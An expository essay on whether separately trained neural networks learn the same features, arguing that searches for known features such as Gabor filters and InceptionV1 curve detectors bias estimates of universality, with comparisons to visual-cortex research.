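# The streetlight effect in the search for universal neural network features

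## What universality claims and why the way of searching matters

In the study of artificial neural networks, universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same internal parts. It is a central hypothesis of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps a person can follow. If the claim is true, researchers who take one network apart learn something about many others. Otherwise, they may have to start again with each new network. Much of the best-known evidence comes from studies in which researchers knew beforehand what they were looking for, so it is hard to tell how far the results extend to the rest of the network.

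### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is made of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function (in many networks, one that turns negative totals into zero). The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. Researchers call the random starting point the seed. When two networks of the same design start from different seeds, nothing in the procedure makes the twelfth neuron of one do the same job as the twelfth neuron of the other.

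A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or the fact that a text is in French. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents the feature, with a high activation when the property is present and a low one otherwise. More generally, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted mix of a layer's neurons. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them into a computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out much of this vocabulary, describes a circuit in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The weights in this circuit make a car detector respond to windows at the top of a patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

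In the next layer, the network no longer gives the car feature its own neuron, but spreads it over several that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suggest that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still tell dogs from cars as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and researchers who inspected it closely found no subtle property that the three share.

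Superposition makes features hard to count. A layer of *n* neurons has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so the layer can hold far more features than neurons. Researchers now often look for feature directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. But nobody has a complete list of the features in any large network.

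### The claim in its strong and weak forms

Olah and colleagues defined universality as the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They labelled the claim speculative and called their evidence, a couple of low-level features found in several image networks, "anecdotal". If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and reuse it from network to network. If it mostly failed, they would do better to concentrate on a handful of socially important networks. The stakes are similar for language models. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that many detailed findings come from toy or small models and would apply to large ones only if universality holds.

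The word "analogous" can be read in many ways. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguished two versions of the claim. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that common principles underlie the solutions, but each model implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their experiments on small networks trained on a mathematical task supported the weak version and gave evidence against the strong one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) adopted the distinction and listed some possible causes of the variation, including random seeds and network architecture.

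The definitions of these terms have since changed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), weak universality means that models converge on the same algorithms even if they encode information differently, and strong universality means that the internal representations themselves converge on a shared form. Two networks with identical features and different wiring would fail the strong test of 2023, which also requires the same circuits, but might pass this newer one. *What, Where, and How* (2026) divides the claim differently again. It compares two models of program code across two languages and finds that the same concepts had circuits in both models, but that the models processed those concepts at different depths and built up the circuits differently over the layers. With only two models, these differences cannot be attributed specifically to the training data, the architecture or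 the seed.

Researchers also look for universality by comparing whole representations, meaning the activations of all the neurons in a layer at once. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects findings that representations are similar across training datasets, training objectives and even vision and language, and that they become more similar as models get larger and better. These findings are encouraging for universality, but comparing whole representations is a poor substitute for comparing features. Chughtai and colleagues doubt that such measures capture what researchers want to know, since networks may learn similar features in different ways. Olah and colleagues have the opposite worry, that a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies could have highly correlated activations and still be importantly different features.

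At the level of features, then, universality is best treated as a rate, the share of one network's features that recur in another. Any estimate of that share depends on which features the researchers examined.

### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is the bias that comes from searching where looking is easy rather than where the answer is most likely to be. An old joke illustrates it. A policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a street lamp, then asks whether he is sure he dropped them there. The man says he dropped them in the park, but the light is better here. Versions of the joke go back at least to the 1920s. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought it into the methodology of the behavioural sciences as "the principle of the drunkard's search", though "streetlight effect" is now the more common name.

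The streetlight effect has been measured unusually well in research on human genes. Dunham (2018), in *Human genes*, used the term for the way attention clusters on a few well-known genes out of some 20,000. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, then asked where the others drop out. They took 148 studies that had measured gene activity across the whole genome. These studies had found 18,295 genes whose activity changed in at least one experiment, but their titles and abstracts named only 161. The full set of 18,295 had previously been studied about as much as human genes in general, while the 161 had been studied far more. A title has room for only a gene or two, which explains why so few were named, but the preference for well-known genes remained when Richardson and colleagues counted just one randomly chosen gene per paper.

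A decent early find keeps people searching near it, and this habit seems to make breakthroughs less likely. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) found that diseases with promising genetic targets early on were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases where the early efforts had failed.

Interpretability researchers have applied the term to their own work. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small, an early language model, produces the right name at the end of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. When they presented the result, they called this kind of work "streetlight interpretability". They had chosen the task largely because it was crisp and algorithmic, and they thought it was probably unrepresentative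 of how easy interpretation is in general. Bereska and Gavves use the phrase more harshly, for arguments that rest on a few convincing examples from toy models.

### Where recognition enters a study

In interpretability, the streetlight stands for recognition, a researcher's ability to say in a short phrase what a feature is. Recognition can affect a study through the choice of target, the test, or the write-up.

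The streetlight effect can most obviously enter a targeted search through the choice of target, because researchers describe a feature or circuit before they examine the network. Rai and colleagues describe a study of this kind in which Gurnee and colleagues drew up a list of 100 features in advance and looked for them in seven language models. For each feature, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a few neurons' activations whether the feature was present in the text. The results could not include any feature outside the original 100.

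A fixed question can also keep people from noticing other patterns in their data. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students invented data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. Some students had three specific hypotheses to test, while the others only had to say what they concluded. The data formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. The odds of finding it were almost five times higher for the students without hypotheses. The experiment had only 33 students, and a gorilla is easy to recognize. A feature that matches no human concept would be harder to notice in a plot, so open-ended looking may help less inside a network than it did here.

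The choice of test can also bias a search, though this is harder to notice. If someone had tested the cat-and-car neuron only on animal photographs, it would have passed as a cat detector. Scoring rules can have a similar effect. Rai and colleagues quote instructions from Elhage and colleagues that told people judging neurons in a language model to mark a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. This rule is reasonable, but it leaves out weak firings and any consistent pattern that the judge cannot put into words. The method used to read a network can also hide features. One common method translates a model's intermediate activations into the next words they favour. When a model is about to translate the French word "nourriture", this may well show "food", but it is unlikely to show that the model has registered the text as French.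 If a study of universality accepts a match only when a person can name the feature, it will count every feature that people cannot name as unshared, even if both networks have it.

Selection can also happen in the write-up. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that cherry-picked results are not enough to show that anyone understands a neuron, and the gene studies show how strong the selection can be even when the measurement was complete. This matters even for unsupervised search, which extracts or matches units by a general rule with no named target. What researchers recognize doesn't determine what such a search looks for, but it can still influence which results they report, because the output may run to thousands of features and a person decides which dozen go into the figure.

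### How far a targeted search can mislead

In a hypothetical network with 1,000 features, 100 belong to types that researchers already know. Most of those 100 recur in a second network, but most of the other 900 do not.

| | Features | Recur in second network | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| All others | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Whole network | 1,000 | 270 | 27% |

A targeted search for the known types gives a sharing rate of 90%. That is correct for those types but far too high for the network as a whole, where the true rate is 27%. The search also misses two thirds of the shared features (180 of 270).

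In general, let *p* be the proportion of features that belong to known types, and let $u_{\text{known}}$ and $u_{\text{other}}$ be the rates at which the two groups recur. The overall rate is

$$u = p \cdot u_{\text{known}} + (1 - p) \cdot u_{\text{other}}$$

and the error from reporting $u_{\text{known}}$ in its place is

$$u_{\text{known}} - u = (1 - p)(u_{\text{known}} - u_{\text{other}}).$$

In the example, the error is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percentage points. It shrinks as the search covers more of the network, and it vanishes if the two groups recur equally often. But a targeted search measures only $u_{\text{known}}$. If *p* is 10%, $u_{\text{known}}$ is 90%, and nothing is known about the other features, the overall rate could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. In a real network *p* is also uncertain, since nobody has the full list of features. A random sample of the same size, 100 of the 1,000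 features, would usually give an estimate within about nine points of the true rate of 27%. But researchers would need a way to tell whether a feature recurs without first knowing what it is.

The targeted search can also underestimate universality. If the known types recur 60% of the time and the others 95%, it gives an estimate of 60%, while the true rate is 91.5%. This would happen if networks reliably learned regularities in their data that people have no words for, while the features people tend to name appeared only with some random seeds.

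There is some reason to expect the first pattern, since a type of feature may be well known because it kept turning up in one network after another. A high recurrence rate would then be partly built into the list. This is a guess about how the lists came about, and the size of the effect is unknown. Still, it seems unsafe to assume that the two groups are alike. In genetics, *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that understudied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger and active in fewer tissues, properties that also make them harder to study by standard methods.

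### What a fixed target is good for

If researchers describe a feature precisely and say what would count as finding it before they examine a new network, they may fail to find it. That failure would show that the feature is not universal, at least not in the form they described. Circuits allow an even stricter test because, as Olah and colleagues note, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

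An unsupervised search is less likely to fail so clearly. Matching 1,000 features against 1,000 others takes a million comparisons, so a rule with a false-match rate of one in 10,000 will produce about a hundred spurious pairs. Some other pairs will be correlated but different, like the fur detector and the dog detector. To rule out both kinds of false match, researchers have to characterize particular features and check that both networks contain those features rather than stand-ins for them. Yanai and Lercher are enthusiastic about exploration, but they accept that it produces false patterns and that hypothesis tests are needed to remove them. Unsupervised searches also start with assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is built on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time.

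A targeted search can therefore give a precise answer about its target but no information about the remaining features. Finding the same feature in ten more networks would make the estimate of $u_{\text{known}}$ more certain but leave $u_{\text{other}}$ as uncertain as before, and $u_{\text{other}}$ has nine tenths of the weight in the invented example.

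## Gabor filters in image networks and visual cortex

Gabor filters are the most familiar candidates for a universal feature. Each is a small patch of fading stripes that responds to edges or lines at one angle. Researchers expect to find them in the first layer of networks trained on photographs, and neuroscientists use them to describe cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. This resemblance between networks and brains is weaker evidence for universality than it seems, because the cells were famous before modern image networks existed, so anyone who examined such a network already knew what to look for.

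### The Gabor function

A filter is a grid of weights that a neuron applies to a patch of an image. The weighted total is large when the patch resembles the filter. In a Gabor filter, the weights follow a wave that fades away from the centre. Mathematically, this is a sinusoid multiplied by a Gaussian, or bell curve:

$$g(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\right)$$

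$$x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$$

The angle *θ* rotates the whole pattern. The wavelength *λ* is the distance from one bright stripe to the next, and *σ* sets how quickly the stripes fade. The number *γ* controls the outline, and when it is below 1, the patch is longer along the stripes than across them. The phase *ψ* shifts the stripes sideways. At 0° a bright stripe runs through the centre, which suits detecting a line, and at 90° the centre falls between a bright stripe and a dark one, which suits detecting an edge.

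With so many parameters, the function can fit patterns that hardly look striped. If *λ* is much larger than *σ*, the wave barely changes before it fades out. With *ψ* at 0°, the filter is then a blob. With *ψ* at 90°, the cosine becomes $-\sin(2\pi x'/\lambda)$, which is close to $-2\pi x'/\lambda$ near the centre. The filter is then roughly proportional to *x'* times a Gaussian, which is the shape of a Gaussian's first derivative, with one dark lobe beside one bright lobe. "Looks like a Gabor" is therefore a weak description without the fitted parameters and the size of the error.

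### From cats to the first layer

In the 1950s and 1960s, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed cats and monkeys simple pictures, such as a black bar on a white background, and found individual neurons that responded only to very specific images. The model that grew out of this work treats a "simple cell" in V1 as a single filter, elongated along one axis, followed by a rule that converts the filter's output into a firing rate. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) describes the usual model of a "complex cell", which squares the outputs of two such filters with shifted phases and adds them. This model responds the same way to a pattern and its photographic negative.

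Researchers then carried the expectation over to artificial networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues call it "a widely accepted fact" that the first layer of a vision model trained on natural images will learn Gabor filters. They begin their case for universality with this claim. If the first layer is always the same and later layers also contain meaningful features, they ask, would it be surprising for those features to recur too? *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, also cites a consensus rather than a measurement, but it is a little more cautious, saying that Gabor filters "often" form in the first layer.

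According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85% of the filters in InceptionV1's first layer detect either lines or contrasting colours. Researchers sorted the filters by hand into groups they described as ad hoc. The 85% includes the colour detectors, so the share of Gabor filters must be lower. The researchers also found these filters messier than those in other networks, and guessed that the training signal had barely reached the first layer. A stricter test would fit a Gabor function to every first-layer filter in many networks and report how many fit badly. Without such a test, it is hard to know how much of the agreement depends on judging the filters leniently.

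The filters also depend on the training method. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes a way to train a network without human labels. The method sorts images into clusters according to the network's own outputs, trains the network to predict each image's cluster, and repeats. When the researchers trained the image network AlexNet this way on ordinary colour photographs, most of its first-layer filters captured only colour. Edge-detecting filters appeared when the researchers first passed the images through a Sobel filter, a standard operation that picks out edges by measuring how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel. This result covers one design and one training method, and other networks do learn edge filters from raw photographs, so it is only a partial counterexample to the idea that natural images alone are enough to produce them.

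### Sparse coding finds edges without a template

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field reported that filters resembling those of simple cells emerge when a program searches for an economical way to describe natural images. Nobody gives the program a Gabor function to match, so the result is a good reply to the charge that researchers read Gabor filters into their data. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they set out the idea at greater length and proposed that V1 uses a sparse code, in which only a few units are active for any given image.

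The program approximates each image patch *I* as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$ from a dictionary, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$. It tries to minimize

$$E = \sum_x \Big[I(x) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big]^2 + \beta\sum_i S(a_i).$$

The first term is the error, summed over the pixels *x*. The second penalizes activity, where *S* grows with the size of the coefficient (the absolute value is a common choice) and *β* sets how much sparseness matters relative to accuracy. For each patch, the program holds the patterns fixed and finds the best coefficients. It then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce *E* over many patches, and repeats. It also has to keep the overall strength of the patterns fixed, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty by making the patterns stronger and the coefficients smaller.

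A small example shows why this favours edges. Take an 8 × 8 patch whose left half is dark (−1) and whose right half is bright (+1). If each dictionary entry is a single pixel, the program needs 64 coefficients of size 1, and the penalty is 64*β*. If one entry is instead a vertical edge with the same overall strength as a single-pixel entry, its pixels are each ±1/8. A single coefficient of 8 then reproduces the patch exactly, and the penalty is only 8*β*.

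Edges in photographs appear at many positions and angles, and they seldom run straight for long. Waves that cross an entire image patch describe edges poorly, because many waves must be combined to produce a sharp change in one place and cancel out elsewhere. A few short, oriented pieces of edge can describe most contours, while the rest stay at zero. The sparse autoencoders that researchers now use on language models make a similar trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, but they describe a network's activations instead of pixels.

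Sparse coding predicts how units respond as well as the shapes of their filters. Olshausen and Field were particularly interested in overcomplete codes, which have more patterns than the images have effective dimensions. The patterns then overlap, and only those needed to represent a given image are used. A unit's response therefore differs slightly from that of a linear filter, because it depends partly on whether another unit can represent the same edge. Olshausen and Field suggested that this could explain the mild nonlinearity that experimenters see in simple cells.

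It is less certain that V1 works this way. *V1 and information coding* argues that most of the redundancy in images lies in simple relations between pairs of pixels, and that the retina has already largely removed this redundancy. It also argues that the more complex regularities that remain carry much of the useful information about objects. On this view, V1 is unlikely to be devoted to making the code more efficient, especially as its representation is overcomplete. In the lecture *What I think the other 85% is doing*, Olshausen offers a different reason for sparse coding: it makes the structure of an image explicit.

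This disagreement about the brain does not affect the mathematical result. Natural images and a sparseness requirement are enough to produce edge-like patterns, which gives some reason to expect them in separately trained networks. But a network trained to label photographs minimizes a different quantity, and sparse coding does not predict how many of the network's filters should be edge-like.

### The 85% of V1 that the textbook model leaves out

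Olshausen and Field also made one of the best-known arguments that the textbook account of V1 is badly incomplete. They multiplied the share of neurons that experiments had adequately sampled by the share of those neurons' behaviour that existing models could explain.

The first fraction is low because of how experimenters found neurons. They moved a single microelectrode through the cortex until they picked up a cell, and this method favours cells that fire often. Estimates from the brain's energy use put the average rate in primate cortex below about one spike per second, yet many studies reported background rates well above that. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, illustrates the bias by assuming that firing rates follow an exponential distribution, with many quiet cells and a few busy ones. If the mean rate is *m* and the electrode misses every cell below a threshold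 *t*, then

$$\text{share missed} = 1 - e^{-t/m}, \qquad \text{mean rate of cells found} = m + t.$$

With a mean of 1 spike per second and a threshold of 0.8, the experimenter misses 55% of the cells, and the rest average 1.8 spikes per second. The recordings would look normal, with no sign of the missing cells.

Olshausen estimates that experiments missed 50–60% of V1 neurons because they fire at low rates, another 5–10% because their electrical signals are small, and another 5–10% because they didn't respond to the experimenters' pictures. These groups overlap somewhat, so his "generous" estimate is that experiments had adequately sampled 40% of the population.

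The second fraction comes from tests on natural scenes. Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same film, and no model can predict this noise. Researchers therefore measure a model against the explainable variance, the part of the variation in responses that is not noise. Stephen David and Jack Gallant recorded V1 neurons while showing films that imitated what a cell would receive as an animal looked around a scene. Carandini and colleagues report that a model combining many orientations and stripe widths predicted about 40% of the explainable variance. This model is more flexible than a single Gabor filter, so a wrong choice of stripes does not fully explain the shortfall.

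In their final calculation, Olshausen and Field estimate the explained share at 30–40% and multiply it by 0.4. This gives 12–16%, which leaves about 85% of V1 function unexplained.

The calculation counts every neuron that experimenters missed as completely unexplained. That is a reasonable summary of what anyone had shown, but not a reasonable estimate of where the model fails. If the model worked just as well on the missing cells, it would explain 30–40% of V1, and the unexplained share would drop from 85% to 60–70%. That difference comes entirely from not knowing how well the model works on unsampled cells. Extending the recurrence rate of known features to all the others in a network raises the same problem, except that in V1 the model does rather poorly even on the well-studied cells.

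The choice of pictures is a separate problem. An 8 × 8 patch with 64 shades of grey has $2^{384}$ possible versions, more than $10^{100}$, so an experimenter has to select a tiny sample. Researchers mostly chose spots, bars and gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), which are ideal for studying a linear filter. In a nonlinear system, however, responses to these simple images need not predict responses to a combination of them. David and colleagues found that filters estimated from one kind of stimulus predicted responses to that kind better than to others. A description based only on gratings can therefore be accurate for gratings but may not predict how the cell responds to natural scenes, such as a forest.

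Olshausen's third complaint, in his contribution to the review by Carandini and colleagues, is that pressure to "tell a story" encourages researchers to show where a theory works rather than where it fails. He cites studies suggesting that even the division into simple and complex cells might result from how researchers analyse the data. He also questions whether the cells represent edges at all, since engineers had not been able to detect even the outline of an object with such filters. This doubt matters for universality because two systems could use similar filters for different purposes, and labelling both "edge detectors" would hide the difference.

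Another difficulty is that V1 neurons respond mainly to each other. According to estimates Olshausen collected, 60–80% of the variation in the response of a neuron in V1's main input layer depends on other V1 neurons or on inputs from outside the direct visual pathway. A filter applied only to the incoming image leaves out most of this influence.

### A survey of 60,000 mouse neurons

The Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, later used a standard procedure to record large populations of neurons instead of hunting for responsive cells. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (2023) explains that the institute did this because much of the foundational work on vision used stimuli that experimenters had tuned by hand to individual neurons, usually in one area at a time. Saskia de Vries and colleagues analysed nearly 60,000 neurons from 243 awake adult mice,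 covering six visual areas and four layers of the cortex. They genetically modified the mice so that active neurons would glow, which let them record many cells at once under a microscope, including quiet ones.

Each mouse saw a fixed set of stimuli that included moving and still gratings, scattered spots, photographs and film clips, among them the opening shot of Orson Welles's *Touch of Evil*. The researchers then grouped the neurons by which kinds of stimulus they responded to reliably, and checked the groups against models of visual responses.

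The Allen Institute (2019) announced that fewer than 10% of the neurons behaved as the textbook model predicts. About two thirds of the others responded reliably to some stimuli, but in more specialized ways than the model allows. The rest, roughly 30% of all the neurons, were active but did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli. They were the largest single class, and their share grew in the higher visual areas. According to de Vries, the cells Hubel and Wiesel described do exist, but they "turn out to be a very small fraction of all neurons in the cortex."

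The 10% figure does not directly test the 85% argument. Olshausen and Field estimated the share of V1's behaviour that models explained, mainly from work on cats and monkeys, while de Vries and colleagues counted neurons in six areas of the mouse brain. The Allen Institute points out that cats and primates see more sharply at the centre of their gaze than mice do, and that mouse vision may be different. The announcement also does not give the cut-off that separated textbook cells from the rest, and a looser one would raise the 10% figure.

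The survey also cannot rule out a simple description for the silent third, since other films might have excited those cells. Running explained only a small part of the variation, so the animals' movement does not seem to be the missing factor. The survey does establish how much the older method of choosing cells mattered. Experimenters who stop a single electrode only at cells with reliable responses will mostly record the kinds of cells that their pictures can excite. More direct evidence against the textbook shape in mice comes from images that researchers have synthesized to excite particular neurons, which often differ from Gabor patterns.

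### Clustering the filters of trained networks

An artificial network is easier to survey than a brain because researchers can read every weight. In studies from 2024 and 2025, Zahra Babaiee and colleagues sorted millions of trained filters without specifying any shapes in advance. They used depthwise-separable networks, whose filters are much easier to sort.

In an ordinary layer of an image network, each filter covers all the input channels at once (a channel is the grid of activations that one filter produces across the image). With *C* channels going in and out and filters *k* pixels wide, such a layer has $k^2C^2$ weights. A depthwise-separable layer first applies one *k* × *k* filter to each channel separately, then mixes the channels at each point without using neighbouring points. This takes $k^2C + C^2$ weights. With 96 channels and 7 × 7 filters, the number falls from 451,584 to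 13,920. Each of the small filters is also a single flat picture that researchers can compare with any other, in deep layers as well as shallow ones, which is more useful for interpreting the network than the reduction in weights.

Babaiee and colleagues found that these pictures fell into a few clusters resembling Gaussians and their derivatives. The same types appeared at different depths, in different architectures and after training on different kinds of images. They then searched for the smallest set of filters that could replace the whole collection. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern network of this design, eight were enough to avoid a major loss of performance. The researchers called these "master key filters" and proposed that depthwise filters tend towards such a set whatever the data or architecture.

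Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, compared the eight with idealized mathematical shapes. Most of them are only loosely related to Gabor filters:

| Filters | Shape | Relation to a Gabor filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Very fine first derivatives, about half a pixel off centre | Similar to a Gabor with less than one full stripe cycle |
| 5–6 | Broader first derivatives, one dark lobe and one bright | Similar to a Gabor with less than one full stripe cycle |
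| 7 | Sharpening filter, which subtracts the surroundings from the centre | Not a Gabor, since it has no preferred angle |
| 8 | Gaussian blob | A Gabor only if the wavelength is extremely long |

Six of the eight filters respond to a change in brightness in one direction, so the search found edge filters even though it was not designed to look for them. But the filters lack the repeated stripes that distinguish a Gabor from simpler edge filters. The grid is large enough to show such stripes, since three full cycles fit in seven pixels. Someone who had started with a Gabor function and a tolerant standard of fit could have reported that most of the filters were Gabors, and might have overlooked the sharpening filter.

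Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the network's learned filters with the idealized ones to test whether the idealized shapes captured what mattered. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the network was almost as accurate with eight idealized filters as with filters trained from scratch. Training the widths of the Gaussians improved accuracy only marginally. Replacing the filters is a much better test than visual resemblance, since a wrong description should have damaged the network's performance.

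The researchers' expectations could have influenced the experiment. Tony Lindeberg had worked since the early 1990s on scale-space theory, which starts from assumptions about how a vision system should treat changes such as shifts and enlargements, and derives Gaussians and their derivatives as the natural first filters. The experiment compared several ways of fitting shapes from this family, so it shows that Gaussian derivatives work well, but not that eight well-chosen Gabor functions would have done worse. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the original clustering, so this is not an independent replication.

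A network could learn more than eight distinct filters and still perform well when researchers replace them with only eight, because the mixing step can build new filters out of old ones. For example, adding a horizontal and a vertical derivative in the right proportions gives a derivative at any angle. The evidence that the learned filters are similar comes from the clusters, while the replacement experiment shows that any remaining variety is mostly dispensable.

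The clustering covers ConvNeXt's depthwise filters, not the first layer that the "widely accepted fact" describes. These filters come after an ordinary layer that cuts the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. The eight shapes are therefore not evidence for or against the claim that first layers learn Gabor filters. The finding is broader in one respect, because similar shapes recur throughout the network and in several networks.

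Deeper in the network, though, a filter's shape is much weaker evidence of the feature it helps to compute. In the first layer, a filter acts on pixels, so a derivative filter detects edges in the image. In a later layer, the same filter might act on a channel that responds to fur, and would then mark where fur begins or ends. What the channel represents depends on the mixing weights, which the clustering ignores, so two networks could share all eight filters and still combine them into entirely different features. The mixing weights also far outnumber the filter weights. In the last stage of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, which has 768 channels, the small filters make up at most 6% of the weights in each block.

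## Curve detectors in image networks

Curve detectors are neurons that respond to an arc at a particular angle, such as part of the rim of a plate. Researchers know them best from InceptionV1, where they appear a few layers after the Gabor filters. At that depth the shape of a neuron's weights is not enough to identify it, so researchers have to show what it responds to. They have done this very thoroughly for InceptionV1, but there is much less evidence that other networks contain the same neurons.

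### What the neurons respond to

The best-known curve detectors are ten of the 480 neurons in a layer called mixed3b. According to Olah and colleagues, these neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. They respond slightly more strongly if the two sides of the curve differ in colour, though the particular colours hardly matter. They also respond slightly more strongly if short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, an effect the researchers call "combing".

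Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at a particular angle. As a curve rotates, one neuron's activation falls while its neighbour's rises, and together the ten neurons cover most of the circle. Curve orientations span the full 360° because a half turn changes an arc that bulges upwards into one that bulges downwards, whereas a straight line looks the same after 180°. A few angles have no neuron of their own, but some "double curve" neurons, which respond to arcs at two very different angles, partly fill these gaps.

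Olah and colleagues define curve detectors narrowly, excluding neurons that use curves to detect a larger shape, such as a circle or a spiral, and neurons that respond to lines or sharp corners. A circle detector in another network would therefore not count as a curve detector.

### How earlier units build them

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in stages. Gabor filters feed into line detectors and tiny curve detectors, which feed into early curve detectors in the layer before mixed3b. Many of these early detectors also respond weakly to arcs rotated 180° from their preferred orientation. The researchers call these responses "echoes", and the detectors in mixed3b don't have them.

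The weights show how the last stage works. Let $x_k(p)$ be the activation of earlier unit *k* at position *p* in a 5 × 5 grid. The detector for angle *θ* computes roughly

$$a_\theta = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_k \sum_p w_{\theta,k}(p)\,x_k(p)\Big).$$

If unit *k* detects early curves at the same angle, its weights are positive along an arc through the grid and close to zero or slightly negative elsewhere. The total is therefore high when small curves line up to form a larger one. If unit *k* detects curves at the opposite angle, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bulges the opposite way lowers the total. This probably helps remove the echoes. The pattern of weights rotates with *θ*, so the same explanation applies to all ten neurons. The formula is a simplification, because the layer computes this in two steps and sets negative values to zero in between.

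### Seven arguments that they detect curves

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for the label "curve detector". Each could have exposed a different kind of mistake.

| Argument | What the researchers did | Mistake it could have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Adjusted an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation | The neuron responds most strongly to something else |
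| Dataset examples | Examined photographs that produce strong and weaker activations | Something unrelated in photographs also excites the neuron |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves, lines and corners, and measured the activations | Any line or corner at the right angle is enough |
| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs that excite one neuron | The neurons detect different things, not one thing at different angles |
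| Feature implementation | Read the weights coming from earlier units | The neuron has strong inputs unrelated to curves |
| Feature use | Read the weights going to later units | Later units use the neuron for something other than curved shapes |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the weights of a new circuit by hand | The proposed way of detecting curves does not work |

Photographs are the best way to check whether a neuron also responds to something unexpected, because the researchers do not decide what is in them. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 images for one of the ten neurons without seeing its activations. The images came from across the whole range of activations, and those that activated the neuron most strongly reliably contained curves. Many of the images that activate it most are of clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock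 detector. Labels based on photographs can still be wrong. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units that a common labelling method had classed as object detectors, and found that the units missed many of the objects and often responded when the object was absent.

The weaker activations are harder to interpret. The neuron is active in about 11% of cases, usually only slightly. To summarize its behaviour, the researchers weighted each activation level by its size as well as its frequency. If *p(a)* is the frequency of activation *a* and *c(a)* is the proportion of images at that level that Cammarata labelled as curves or imperfect curves, then

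$$\text{share due to curves} = \frac{\int a\,p(a)\,c(a)\,da}{\int a\,p(a)\,da}.$$

This came to 55%. The researchers then checked which earlier units had activated the neuron on the remaining images, and saw faint curves in many of those images that Cammarata had missed. They suggested that the neuron was better than a person at spotting curves. That may be right, but the second check was not blind, and people looking for faint curves tend to find some. The true figure could well be higher than 55%, but the blind test doesn't show that.

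Reading the incoming weights complements tests on images because it can reveal a cause that no test image contained. The researchers saw no sign of one, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used what they had learned from the weights to build a curve-detecting circuit by hand. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the natural ones do, across a range of sizes and angles, though the circuit worked less well with colour and texture. This is impressive evidence that they had understood how the network detects curves. The comparison used only curves, so it shows little about whether the natural neurons do anything else.

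Feature visualization has a similar limit, since it mainly shows what excites a neuron most. Networks also process the artificial images it produces very differently from photographs. Feature use is the weakest of the seven arguments. Later units that detect circles and spirals would also need a general detector for object boundaries, so their use of a neuron doesn't show that it is specifically a curve detector.

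Together, the arguments make a strong case about InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues concluded that anything else that excites the neurons must be rare or excite them less, which seems fair for the ten neurons they studied.

### What a drawn curve can measure

Clear curves are uncommon in photographs, and they do not come labelled with their size and angle. The researchers therefore wrote a program to draw them. For an arc of radius *r* at angle *θ*, they recorded the activation $a_i(r,\theta)$ of neuron *i* and compared it with the neuron's average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on ordinary images:

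$$z_i(r,\theta) = \frac{a_i(r,\theta)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The best drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average. Barely visible changes in size or angle could shift the response by several standard deviations, so the detectors are rather fragile.

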